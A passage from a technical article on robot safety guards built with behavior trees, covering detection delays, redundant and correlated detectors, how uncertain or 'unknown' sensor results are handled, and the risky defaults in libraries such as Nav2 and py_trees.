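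However, the 3-of-5 rule always delays the alarm, by at least 0.2 seconds after the first detection at ten frames per second. Suppose a person steps out 0.8 meters ahead of a robot that drives at one meter per second and needs half a meter to stop. The robot has 0.3 seconds to begin braking, so the rule is just fast enough. If the person also walks toward the robot at 1.4 meters per second, at most 0.13 seconds remain, and the alarm comes too late.

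A slow model makes such a rule impractical. If a VLM takes 1.28 seconds per answer, as IntentNav's does on average, the third answer arrives 3.8 seconds after the camera takes the first image. Frame filters therefore suit fast detectors, but a designer still has to subtract the filter's delay from the time available for braking.

### The supervisor in a Renault Mégane

Conejo, Puig and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a persistence time on a real car, an automated Renault Mégane. They built a behavior tree that monitors the car's driving software for faults such as excessive speed or a departure from the planned path, and responds with an action such as emergency braking. A program generates the tree from the manufacturer's hazard analysis, translating each "and" into a Sequence and each "or" into a Fallback.

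The conditions are hand-written rules rather than trained models, but they can still raise false alarms. One rule checks whether the car is driving faster than the speed limit or the speed requested by the navigation software. When an obstacle or a sharp curve appears, the requested speed drops at once, but the car needs time to slow down. In early tests, the rule therefore repeatedly reported a fault during normal braking.

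Conejo and colleagues tuned an *admissible anomaly time*, the longest a deviation may last before it counts as a fault. If this time is too short, the supervisor treats normal braking as a fault, and if it is too long, the supervisor reacts too late. They do not state the value they chose.

They then caused faults deliberately in 80 tests, 47 with a single fault and 33 with several. On average, the supervisor identified the right fault in 94% of cases. In normal driving, it raised false alarms in 2% of cases. The average detection delay ranged from 0.10 to 0.15 seconds, depending on the fault. They counted any detection later than 0.5 seconds as a miss. At 50 kilometers per hour, a car travels about two meters in 0.15 seconds and seven in half a second.

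Most of the errors were confusions between faults. For example, the supervisor mistook one fault for another in 14% of cases, which does no harm if both lead to the same response. It mistook only one of the seven faults for normal driving, in 6% of cases, but this error leaves the safety branch switched off. The supervisor also identifies only one fault at a time, because the Fallback stops at the first hazard it finds.

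In one test, a deliberate fault held the steering at a constant angle so that the car drifted off its path. The supervisor applied the emergency brake once the car had left the permitted corridor, and the car stopped 1.07 seconds after the detection (1.25 seconds according to another passage). The time from the start of the fault to the stop was longer, because the car first had to drift out of the corridor.

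These results do not apply to a camera-based PersonNear? check. A speed rule compares two numbers that the car already has, and its false alarms came from a known cause that lasts about as long as the car takes to slow down, so an engineer can set the anomaly time to match. A detector's false alarms and misses have no such typical duration, so the engineer has to choose the setting from recorded encounters.

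The conformal method can calibrate the cut-off and the filter together. The engineer first fixes a rule such as 3 of 5, then counts an encounter as missed if the filtered condition does not return Success while the robot can still brake. Lowering the cut-off can only turn misses into detections, as the proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues requires. The resulting limit on missed encounters also covers alarms that come too late.

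## Redundant checks with several sensors or models

If a detector gives a kneeling worker a low score in every frame, filtering the scores over time won't trigger the alarm, and a cut-off low enough to detect the worker may cause so many false alarms that the robot keeps stopping. A second detector might detect the worker, but how much it helps depends on how the tree combines the two outputs and how often both detectors miss the same person.

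### Which node lets one alarm stop the robot

In the hazard guard, the two conditions go under a Fallback, which takes the place of PersonNear?:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── Fallback
│   │   ├── PersonA?   condition
│   │   └── PersonB?   condition
│   └── Stop           action
└── Drive              action
```

The inner Fallback returns Success as soon as one detector reports a person. It returns Failure, and so lets the robot drive, only if both report nobody. In the clearance guard, the same rule takes a Sequence:

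```
Sequence
├── ClearA?   condition
├── ClearB?   condition
└── Drive     action
```

If an engineer swaps the two node types, the guard gets worse than it was with one detector. Sequence(PersonA?, PersonB?) starts Stop only when both detectors find the person, and Fallback(ClearA?, ClearB?) lets the robot drive as soon as one of them reports clear floor. Either detector can then cause a miss on its own. Suppose each misses 5% of people and raises false alarms in 3% of empty scenes, with independent errors:

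| Rule | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 5% | 3% |
| Either alarm stops the robot | 0.25% | 5.9% |
| Both must raise the alarm | 9.75% | 0.09% |

The setup in the second row causes almost twice as many needless stops as a single detector. The engineer could also have reached 5.9% false alarms with the first detector alone, by lowering its cut-off. The second detector is therefore worth having only if the pair misses fewer people than the first detector would at that lower cut-off.

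The order of the two conditions affects how long the check takes but not its result. To save time, Conejo and colleagues put the most probable event first in a Fallback. The order also affects the log, because PersonB? gets a tick only when PersonA? returns Failure. The log therefore doesn't show whether detector B would have found the people that A found, so it can't be used to calculate B's own miss rate. Measuring that rate requires running both models on every image and saving their outputs.

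### Voting with a Parallel node

With three or more detectors there are rules in between. Behavior trees have a third kind of inner node for this, the Parallel, which ticks all its children on every tick. In the version that Conejo and colleagues use, it returns Success if a set number k of its n children do. With the same error rates as before, three independent detectors give:

| Detectors that must report a person | Miss | False alarm |
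|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.01% | 8.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.003% |

The middle row beats a single detector on both counts, which explains why two-out-of-three voting is popular. For a clearance guard, the threshold has to be converted from a number of alarms to a number of "clear" reports. If k of n detectors are enough to raise an alarm, at least n − k + 1 must report "clear" for the guard to pass. So if one alarm is to stop the robot, all three detectors must report clear floor.

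Fakhruldeen and colleagues define the Parallel node differently, so that it succeeds only when all its children succeed. If an engineer placed three person detectors under this node, the robot would miss one person in seven (last row of the table).

### When both detectors miss the same person

All these figures assume independent errors. If the second detector instead misses 40% of the people the first one misses, together they miss 5% × 40% = 2% of people, eight times the 0.25% in the table. The second detector still catches 60% of the people the first one misses, down from 95%.

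Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap. Applied to two detectors with miss rates m₁ and m₂, it reads

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is what independent detectors would miss, and the second is the extra overlap. For two detectors that each miss 5%, a joint rate of 2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37. The joint rate can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, so the worst case here is 5%, at which the second detector adds nothing. (Overlapping false alarms, by contrast, make the pair cheaper to run. The combined rate lies between 3% and 6%, and the more the alarms coincide, the lower it is.)

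Assuming that sensors fail independently greatly reduces the testing needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example, the car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Multiplying the miss rates, with an allowance for the limited sample, suggests that at least two sensors would miss the pedestrian in about 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Supporting the same figure by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as many.

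The calculation is wrong if something rare makes two sensors fail at once. If that happens in one encounter in 10,000, the vote fails about ten times as often as calculated, and there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters contain no such case. A plausible cause, given by Werling and colleagues, is that software for both radar and lidar sometimes has trouble telling a stationary object from the background. They therefore estimate each sensor's performance separately for each scenario, such as a stationary object in the lane, which removes the part of the dependence between sensors that comes from the scenario.

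An engineer who doesn't want to rely on any such model can count the encounters in which the whole guard fails. This takes more data. To be 95% sure that the joint miss rate is at most 0.25%, the engineer needs about 1,200 separate encounters without a joint miss. The conformal method also works if it treats the pair as one condition and counts an encounter as missed only when neither detector raises the alarm in time. The result then includes any correlation between the detectors' misses.

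### The voting rule on the chemistry robot

The vial-capping robot combined its sensors with the weighted vote described earlier, in which the weights add up to one and a total of at least 0.5 returns Success. The printed formula contains a stray division by the number of sensors. With that division, no three-sensor check could pass, and a two-sensor check would pass only if both models reported success.

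Without the division, the rule reduces to a familiar one. If two sensors have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, or even 0.51 and 0.49, only the first can reach 0.5 alone, so it determines the result. If both weights are 0.5, either sensor can pass the check alone. With three sensors and every weight below 0.5, any two are enough, whether the weights are equal or 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

Letting either sensor pass a check such as "cap tight" is a mistake, because the danger there is a false Success. That rule is Fallback(TightForce?, TightTouch?), which repeats the mistake in Fallback(ClearA?, ClearB?). The touch model's errors were mostly loose caps that it classified as tight, and with equal weights the combined check would have passed all of these. The combined check made no errors in 50 trials, so presumably the weights were unequal and the force model decided alone.

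If so, the touch model had no influence on the answer. Its 76% accuracy is too low for it to judge caps alone, but it may still be useful as a veto. Sequence(TightForce?, TightTouch?) would use it this way by requiring both models to report a tight cap. Even if the touch model recognized only half of the loose caps, it would halve the force model's false passes, provided the two don't fail on the same caps. It would also add few false rejections, since it seldom rejected a tight cap.

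Fakhruldeen and colleagues report that combining sensors improved the capping checks by 11.7% on average and the rack checks by 3.9%. Those figures compare the combined result with the average of the single sensors. A designer would want to know how it compares with the best one:

| Condition | Best single sensor | Sensors combined |
|---|---|---|
| Cap seated properly | 96% (force) | 94% |
| Cap tight | 94% (force) | 100% |
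| Rack aligned | 95% (camera) | 95% |
| Rack inserted | 94% (force) | 91% |

That comparison gives one gain, one tie and two losses. None of the differences means much, because each figure comes from 50 trials. Even the largest difference in the table, the rise from 94% to 100%, amounts to three errors. Two equally accurate checks would differ by that much about a quarter of the time.

A majority vote was unlikely to improve the check for the seated cap much. The three models were right in 88%, 96% and 82% of trials. If their errors were independent, a two-out-of-three vote would be right in 96.8%, less than a percentage point above the force model alone. Voting works best when the models are similarly accurate, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

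### Where shared errors come from

Engineers of conventional safety equipment call a failure that disables several redundant parts at once a *common-cause failure*. They often quantify it with the beta factor, the share of a part's failures that also disable the others. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values if the parts share their environment, design or maintenance. Two learned detectors on one robot often share all three. Roughly, a beta factor of 10% would give two detectors with 5% miss rates a joint miss rate of about 0.7%, while the 2% joint rate in the example above corresponds to a beta factor of nearly 40%.

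The scene is the most obvious common cause of failure. A worker behind a shelf is hidden from every camera on the robot, and a dim aisle darkens the images every model receives. Shared training is a less obvious one. If two detectors learned from the same public photo dataset, and few people in it are kneeling, both may miss a kneeling worker. Two products from different companies may also be adapted from the same base model.

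Software engineers faced this problem long before trained models, when they had separate teams write the same program in the hope that the teams would make different mistakes. Conejo and colleagues note that such versions often repeat similar errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) attributes this to what the programmers share, such as training and reference material.

The data can also go wrong before it reaches any model. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen or delayed images and calibration errors that shift what a sensor measures while the sensor still appears healthy. If PersonA? and PersonB? both read a camera image that froze two seconds ago, their agreement does not confirm whether a person is there now. Each condition therefore needs its own route from the sensor to the tree, as well as its own model.

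### How often models err together

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured the overlap for object detectors on images from a simulated car. They started with YOLOv8n, a small detector that got 19.4% of objects wrong, counting both missed objects and false detections. Then they added a second detector or a second camera and counted the objects that both got wrong:

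| Added to YOLOv8n | Objects that both got wrong |
|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 15.6% |
| The same model on a second camera | 15.5% |
| YOLOv11n | 14.5% |
| RT-DETR | 9.6% |
| FCOS | 7.8% |

YOLOv5n, an older model from the same family as the first, repeated roughly 80% of the first model's errors. FCOS, which has a different design, repeated roughly 40%, so the figure in the earlier example is realistic for a well-chosen pair of models. Adding four cameras reduced the shared errors to 9.7%, and adding a single RT-DETR model did as much. The added cameras were only 30 to 60 centimeters from the first one and had nearly the same view, so a camera on the warehouse ceiling would probably help more.

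Vision-language models also tend to fail on the same questions. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 of them from eight model families on about 20,000 questions about photographs. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. It estimated that the 17 models were worth about three independent voters. A weighted vote answered 86.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. On 2.5% of the questions, the majority outvoted the best model, which was usually right.

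Language models also tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models assessed the same 1,000 items and were all wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

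However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4%. A majority vote overrules a model that is alone in seeing the person, whereas a guard that stops at any alarm needs only one such model. But this guard also stops at every model's false alarms. Fifteen independent detectors with a false alarm rate of 3% each would stop the robot in 37% of empty scenes.

The share of hazards that every model misses limits how well such a guard can work, and pairwise correlations estimate that share poorly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that on open-ended questions, pairwise correlation understated by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 how often all models were wrong. With three or more detectors, counting the joint misses directly is safer.

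For robots, the best evidence comes from FailBench, the collection of recorded robot attempts. When Navasardyan and colleagues let the three strongest of 13 models vote, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, and the vote took about three times as much computation. The gain was small even though the 13 models mostly failed on different attempts. For an average pair, the attempts that both misjudged made up 28% of those that at least one misjudged. On assembly tasks that depend on contact, the vote scored 0.55, barely better than guessing. A likely reason is that the pictures don't show whether two parts have made contact, and adding models that use the same pictures can't supply that information.

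### Does it help to buy from another developer?

The usual advice is to pick models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports this, since errors were more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture. But errors were also more correlated between accurate models, so models may become less useful as checks on each other as they improve.

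Gorbett and colleagues tested how much model family affects shared errors. They had 15 open-weight language models judge true and false statements, and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to extract each verdict. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors fell from 0.36 for pairs within a family to 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

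The formula for joint misses explains why. For two detectors that each miss 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from about 2.0% to 1.5%. If the detector from the other family misses 8% instead of 5%, the joint rate rises to 1.9%. Two detectors from the same family that each miss only 3% have a joint rate of 1.1%. These correlations come from text, and detectors may behave differently (the gap between YOLOv5n and FCOS was much wider). An engineer should still compare pairs by their joint miss rate, not by developer.

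Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without labeled data. It uses pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "a person is near" and "nobody is near". A model that classifies both as true must be wrong about one, so two models that do this for the same pair and image share an error. An engineer could run two VLMs on such pairs for a month of warehouse images and count how often both models classify both statements as true. The count is a lower limit on their shared errors, but it doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

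The method can't find consistent errors. If both models reject "a person is near" and accept "nobody is near" while the worker kneels in front of the robot, their answers are the same as for an empty floor. In the experiments, after correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' text answers shared, depending on the data set. Finding few contradictions is therefore weak evidence that a pair of models is safe.

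### A sensor that works differently

A lidar doesn't need daylight, so it should fail in different scenes from a camera. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* by running a trained camera detector and a trained lidar detector on the same recorded drives. Among objects of all kinds within ten meters, the camera detector missed 18.7%, the lidar detector missed 15.6%, and both missed the same 5.2%. If the errors had been independent, both detectors would have missed the same 2.9%. The lidar detector missed about 28% of the objects that the camera detector missed. FCOS repeated a larger share of YOLOv8n's errors, but the two studies scored errors differently.

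Across all distances, both detectors missed the same 37.1% of pedestrians, compared with the 29% expected if their misses were independent. Distance is probably one common cause, because a faraway pedestrian covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. The figures also depend on the detectors chosen and on how closely a detection had to match the object's true position. They are too high to use for a warehouse robot, but they show that combining sensors that work on different physical principles reduces the overlap in misses without eliminating it.

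A laser scanner can also detect obstacles without a trained model. The Collision Monitor described earlier stops the robot when enough measured points lie inside a zone, whatever the object is. Unusual postures and gaps in training data therefore don't affect it, but they can affect a second camera model as well as the first. For checking only whether something solid is within braking distance, the scanner is a better addition to a learned PersonNear? condition than a second camera model.

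A common flat lidar scanner has blind spots too, because it measures only one horizontal plane. *Omobot* (2024) describes a small robot that had one collision in half an hour of driving. The paper gives the example of an office chair, where the lidar detects the stem but the robot runs into the wider feet. A scanner at ankle height would detect the kneeling worker's legs but not an arm stretched out above its plane.

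The scanner also can't tell a person from a pallet. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) uses a laser line to raise an alert when anything interrupts it, and a camera model to identify the object, for example as a hand or a foot. Using software to recognize people in the laser data instead would reintroduce classification errors. The service robot in *Socially Aware Motion Planning for Service Robots Using LiDAR and RGB-D Camera* (2024) tracked legs with a lidar, and reflections sometimes caused it to report two people where there was one.

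In the warehouse, the scanner's zone has to stay small, or the robot will stop for every shelf it passes. The camera can check for people farther away, while the robot still has time to slow down gently. The scanner and camera conditions both belong under the inner Fallback, so that either one can stop the robot.

Needless stops for pallets will create pressure to have the camera confirm that the object is a person before the robot brakes. That turns the Fallback into a Sequence. Suppose the scanner misses 1% of people and the camera model misses 5%, independently. With the Fallback, the guard misses 0.05% of people. With the Sequence, it misses almost 6%, nearly six times as many as the scanner alone. The camera's output can instead be used after the robot has stopped, for instance to decide whether to steer around a pallet or wait.

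Other simple sensors suit other hazards. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, detects anything that interrupts a beam, but it protects a fixed doorway rather than the space around a moving robot. A force sensor detects contact, which is useful when a robot screws on a cap, but it detects a person only after the robot has touched them. In the café, the robot could have weighed the cup, since a coffee stain weighs almost nothing.

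No physical measurement can show whether a message is an attempt to extract a password, so a guard against such messages may have only a second learned model as a redundant check. How much the second model helps depends on how many dangerous messages both models miss.

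## Conservative defaults and the answer "unknown"

Even with more sensors, a model sometimes has too little information, for example when a gripper blocks the camera's view or a lamp fails. The condition node still has to return a status at the next tick. Suzuki and colleagues, whose robot uses a VLM for such checks, recommend that the node return Failure when the model is uncertain.

### The smoothie robot's rule

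Their smoothie robot makes up to three attempts at an action before it notifies staff, so a false Failure uses up at most the remaining attempts. A false Success moves the tree on to the next step although the last one failed, and nothing in the tree limits what happens then. For example, the robot closed the blender's lid in only 7 of 10 trials, and the next step is to switch the blender on. (The researchers left the blender unpowered while the robot worked on its own.)

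The rule has only a small downside here. The robot got a strawberry into the blender in 3 of 10 trials, so with a perfect check, the loop would end in Success within three attempts about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). If the VLM is unsure about one in five strawberries that did land in the blender, the loop still ends in Success 62% of the time when each new image gives the VLM a fresh chance to see the strawberry, and 53% of the time when the strawberry stays hidden in every image. The robot would then call staff for 38–47% of strawberries, compared with 34% under a perfect check.

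But if repeating a finished action is harmful, a false Failure does more than use up the remaining attempts. The robot may add a second strawberry to a smoothie that was meant to contain one. If the blender had a single button for on and off, pressing it a second time would switch the blender off.

Suzuki and colleagues did not measure how often the VLM gave false positives or false negatives. A Failure also doesn't show whether the blender looked empty or the VLM's result was uncertain, unless the software records a score or allows a third answer.

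### Where Failure means "no hazard"

The same default works in a clearance guard, but it is dangerous in a hazard guard, where Failure means that nobody is near and the robot would drive whenever the model is unsure. The table shows what each status does, with the dangerous results in bold:

| Status when unsure | Check after an action | AreaClear? in the clearance guard | PersonNear? in the hazard guard |
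|---|---|---|---|
| Success | **The next step starts** | **Drive runs** | Stop runs |
| Failure | The action repeats | Drive does not run | **Drive runs** |
| Running | The tree waits | Drive does not run | Neither Drive nor Stop runs |

Returning Running always holds the task back, but it doesn't start the safety branch. The wheels then stop only if Drive handles the interruption, which py_trees also leaves to the programmer, according to ROS's *py_trees.behaviours module*.

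An engineer can add an explicit stop to the clearance guard:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── AreaClear?    condition
│   └── Drive         action
└── Stop              action
```

If AreaClear? returns Failure, the Fallback now runs Stop. If it returns Running, Stop still does not run, because the Sequence also returns Running and the Fallback does not move on to its next child. For a moving machine, Failure is therefore the better result to return for "unknown" in this tree, and Success is better in the hazard guard.

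When the model's output is uncertain, a condition should generally return the status that leads to the less harmful branch if the model is wrong. The shape of the tree doesn't show which branch that is. In the tree drawn earlier for the Cruise collision, SideImpact? selects PullOver if it returns Success, and the car stays where it is if it returns Failure. The tree has the same shape as a hazard guard, but SideImpact? should return Failure when the output is uncertain, because a pedestrian may be under the car.

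Sometimes no fixed default works, because the tree uses the same condition in two places that need opposite answers. For example, a robot arm with the condition HoldingVial? must be holding a vial before it places one in the rack, and must not be holding one before it picks up the next. Treating "unsure" as holding could make the arm place a vial that isn't there, while treating it as not holding could make the arm reach for a second vial with the first still in its gripper. The tree needs to treat "unknown" as a separate answer.

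### Looking again before acting

Belief Behavior Trees, which Safronov and colleagues introduced in 2020, let a condition be true, false or unknown. These values correspond to Success, Failure and Running. A third kind of inner node, the Skipper, handles the unknown case. Each of the three nodes moves on to its next child after a different status:

| Child returns | Sequence | Fallback | Skipper |
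|---|---|---|---|
| Success | ticks next child | returns Success | returns Success |
| Failure | returns Failure | ticks next child | returns Failure |
| Running | returns Running | returns Running | ticks next child |

A designer can therefore put a condition on the left of a Skipper and an action that gathers evidence on its right, so that the robot gathers evidence only when the condition is unknown.

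Safronov and colleagues also wrote a planner that builds such trees, and they tested it on a household robot that had to find a soda can. At the start, the planner's value for "soda seen" was unknown, so it added a detection step. Detection requires enough light, so the planner added an action before that step to switch on the light. It assumed a 50% chance that the can was in view. To reach its target of a 90% chance of success, it added a subtree that searches other places, which raised the estimate to 87.5%, and then a second one, which raised it to about 97%. In the real run, the robot detected that the room was too dark, turned on the light and eventually found the can on the second table.

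According to these figures, each search finds the can in 75% of the remaining cases, so the chance of success after k searches is 1 − 0.5 × 0.25ᵏ. A target of 99.9% would take five searches. Safronov and colleagues point out that a target close to 1 makes the robot search repeatedly. The formula also assumes that each search is independent of the earlier ones, which is false if the detector doesn't recognize this particular can.

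For the warehouse robot, the hazard guard could look like this:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── Skipper
│   │   ├── PersonNear?    condition, may return Running
│   │   └── StopAndLook    action
│   └── Stop               action
└── Drive                  action
```

If the result of PersonNear? is "unknown", the Skipper ticks StopAndLook, which halts the wheels, switches on a lamp and turns the camera. If the lamp is broken, StopAndLook would normally return Failure. The Skipper would pass that Failure up, the inner Sequence would fail too, and the robot would drive on in the dark.

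In a clearance guard, the dangerous status is Success. If StopAndLook returned Success after finishing its work, the Sequence would tick Drive as if the area were clear. StopAndLook should therefore return only Running in both guards, and the condition can use the new image at the next tick.

The soda planner doesn't follow this advice. Its actions are latched, so a finished action never runs again and keeps returning its last status. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the tree less reactive. A latched check can work for a soda can, which stays where it is, but it would miss a person who arrives after the robot has looked.

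The planner also treats the result of a look as correct. Its model includes the chance that the detector finds no can, but not the chance that it misses a can that is there. If a detector misses the kneeling worker, the condition's value is false rather than unknown, so nothing prompts the Skipper to look again.

Using Running for "unknown" has side effects in software that reserves Running for unfinished actions. According to the BehaviorTree.CPP documentation published by ROS, a condition node cannot define its own response to an interruption, because only nodes that may return Running should have one. In that library, a check that can return "unknown" is better written as an action.

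The statuses also combine differently than logic would suggest. *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (Matheu, Baras and Belta, 2026) describes behavior trees with Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, which ranks the values false < unknown < true. "And" takes the lowest value and "or" the highest, so "unknown or true" is true.

A Fallback does not always return Success when one of its detectors would. Suppose a guard has two detectors, PersonA? and PersonB?, in that order. PersonA? is unsure and returns Running, while PersonB? would find the worker. The Fallback stops at Running and never ticks PersonB?, so Stop doesn't start. Swapping the detectors causes the same failure when PersonB? is unsure and PersonA? would find the worker. A Parallel node that needs only one Success ticks both detectors and returns Success in both cases, as the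 logic requires.

Matheu and colleagues also give a rule for when a condition is unknown. The designer chooses a margin δ, and the condition is unknown whenever the measured quantity is within δ of its threshold. With a limit of two meters and a margin of 0.3, "person closer than two meters" would be unknown between 1.7 and 2.3 meters. The rule suits a distance with a known measurement error, but it cannot be applied when the detector finds no person, because there is no distance to compare with the threshold.

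### Plans that work in every likely scene

Looking again takes time and may not help, so a robot can instead choose actions that work whichever answer is right. Azran and colleagues built a planner on this idea. For each fact, such as whether a cabinet is open, the software reads the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gives to the answers "true", "false" and "null". If "null" is the most probable, the software treats the image as uninformative and keeps its earlier estimate. Otherwise, it rescales the other two probabilities to add up to one and combines them with that estimate.

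The planner then lists possible scenes, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a threshold. It searches for a single plan that reaches the goal from all of them. If the robot assigns a 90% probability to holding a book, that scene alone meets a threshold of 80%, and the plan can assume the robot is holding the book. With a threshold of 95%, the plan must also work if the gripper is empty.

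In one simulated example, the robot had to put a bowl in the sink, but the bowl was out of view in a closed cabinet. A planner that took the VLM's first impression as fact sent the robot straight to the bowl, which it couldn't grasp. The new planner had the robot open the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside. When the robot mistook the radio for the book, as described earlier, its plan was to try placing the book on the shelf, then fetch the book and place it again. (The printed plan leaves out the trips to the shelf.)

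Azran and colleagues call an action safe if its preconditions hold in every scene on the list, and the robot replans before taking any unsafe action. They prove that this lowers the risk of unsafe actions compared with planning for the most probable scene alone. The reduction is at least the threshold minus that scene's probability, so with a threshold of 95% and a probability of 60%, it is at least 35 percentage points. Under this definition, grasping at an absent bowl is unsafe, but driving past a hidden person may count as safe if no precondition concerns people.

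A guard would need a far higher threshold. The software ignores a 0.1% chance that a person is in the aisle unless the threshold exceeds 99.9%. When the planner finds no plan that covers enough scenes, the software lowers the threshold until one exists. This gets a household robot moving again, but makes it less cautious when it has no robust plan. A warehouse robot should stop or call someone instead.

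Repeated images are also a problem, because the method multiplies the odds from each image as though it were independent evidence. Suppose the robot starts at 50%, and for each image the VLM gives a 20% probability that a person is in the aisle, which is odds of 1 to 4. After five nearly identical images, the odds are 1 to 1,024, or a probability of about 0.1%. Under the cost ratio of 1,000 used earlier, that is just low enough for the robot to drive, although the last four images added almost no information.

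Azran and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually have a plan that works in the real scene, provided that the VLM is, in their description, better than a random guess. Their formal definition is much stricter and requires the model to favor the right answer for every fact in every observation. A detector that misses the same worker in every frame violates this condition, and more images then make the estimate worse. The paper's evaluation uses simulated examples and reports no success rates.

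### An empty result from a dark image

"No person found" is evidence of a clear aisle only if the image could have shown a person. The soda robot's planner respected this by requiring enough light before detection. A guard can do the same with checks on its input. In the clearance guard, these go to the left of AreaClear?. In the hazard guard, they have to describe problems, so that any one of them starts the safety branch:

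```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── Fallback
│   │   ├── ImageTooOld?        condition
│   │   ├── ImageTooDark?       condition
│   │   ├── SceneUnfamiliar?    condition
│   │   └── PersonNear?         condition
│   └── Stop                    action
└── Drive                       action
```

ImageTooOld? should measure age from when the camera took the image, since a slow model's answer can already be outdated when it arrives. It can also compare consecutive images. Raw images from a working camera contain noise, so two that match pixel for pixel suggest a frozen feed.

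The brightness check should cover the part of the image where a person would appear. A sunlit doorway can raise the average brightness of the whole image while the floor in front of the robot stays black. A dirty lens may pass a brightness check, so measuring sharpness is useful too.

Unfamiliar input is harder to recognize. A model can assign high confidence to its answer even when an image is unlike anything in its training data, and adding a "null" answer still relies on the same model to choose it. A separate program can compare the image with the training images and flag those that differ strongly. It would probably flag an image taken through a frost-covered lens. But a worker kneeling in an ordinary aisle changes only a small part of the image, so a SceneUnfamiliar? condition based on this comparison may well return Failure along with PersonNear?.

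These checks are useful only if their results reach the tree. When sensor data is late, the Collision Monitor stops the robot, but the related Collision Detector only displays a warning, according to its Nav2 documentation. An engineer who knows the Collision Monitor but installs the Collision Detector could easily assume that the robot will stop.

### What libraries return before any data arrives

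Just after the software starts, a condition has no evidence, and a default value can determine its result without anyone noticing. For example, Nav2's low-battery condition (*is_battery_low_condition.cpp*), which many ROS robots can use without changes, stores "battery low" as a true-or-false value that starts as false. Until the first battery message arrives, the condition therefore returns Failure, the same status as for a full battery.

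Intrinsic's *Behavior trees*, the documentation of a commercial system for programming industrial robots, describes a similar default for a condition that runs a detection skill. The condition is true if the skill finds the object and false if the skill fails. The table shows what these defaults would do in a hazard guard:

| Condition | Result without evidence | Effect in a hazard guard |
|---|---|---|
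| IsBatteryLow in Nav2 | Failure | Task runs |
| CheckBlackboardVariableValue in py_trees | Failure | Task runs |
| WaitForBlackboardVariableValue in py_trees | Running | Neither branch runs |
| Detection skill fails in Intrinsic's system | False | Task runs |

The waiting node in py_trees can't replace PersonNear? even though it looks like the careful choice. According to the ROS documentation, it returns only Success or Running, so it also returns Running when the data shows that nobody is near, and the robot would never drive.

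In Nav2, the gap at startup is usually short. A longer gap begins if battery messages stop later, because the code doesn't check the age of its data. If the last message reported 80%, the condition keeps returning Failure until the battery is empty.

A battery that reports only its voltage causes the same error permanently. In the ROS battery message format, an unmeasured charge percentage is NaN ("not a number"). The condition tests whether the percentage is at or below a minimum, and any such comparison with NaN is false, so the battery never counts as low. Nav2 can be set to compare the voltage instead, which the format requires every message to include. The documentation of a newer Nav2 release still describes only two results, Success if the battery is low and Failure otherwise.

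An older ROS battery node gives two contradictory defaults for the same missing data. It starts with a charge of 0% and a low-battery warning of False. A condition that reads the charge would send the robot to the charger, and one that reads the warning would let it work.

py_trees_ros' *Tutorials* use a newer version of this node in a small hazard guard that flashes a red light when the battery is low. The text explains that without incoming data, the node blocks the rest of the tree. But the tree places the data node and the tasks side by side under a Parallel, which ticks both. The guard then reads the warning's starting value and doesn't flash the light. To get the behavior in the text, a programmer would have to put the data node before the tasks in a Sequence.

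BehaviorTree.CPP lets developers choose the default. In the source code published by ROS, a simple condition returns whatever status the programmer's function returns. Another node runs its child only if a stored value matches an expected one. Otherwise, according to the ROS documentation, it returns a status that can be configured. This setting at least makes the default visible to anyone who reads the tree.

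Empty lists are a less obvious source of defaults. Intrinsic's all_of is true if every condition in its list is true. It is also true for an empty list, as is usual in logic, because no condition is false. A program might build the list of AreaClear? checks from a configuration file, with one check for each camera. If the file is missing, the list is empty, all_of is true, and the robot may drive without any camera check.

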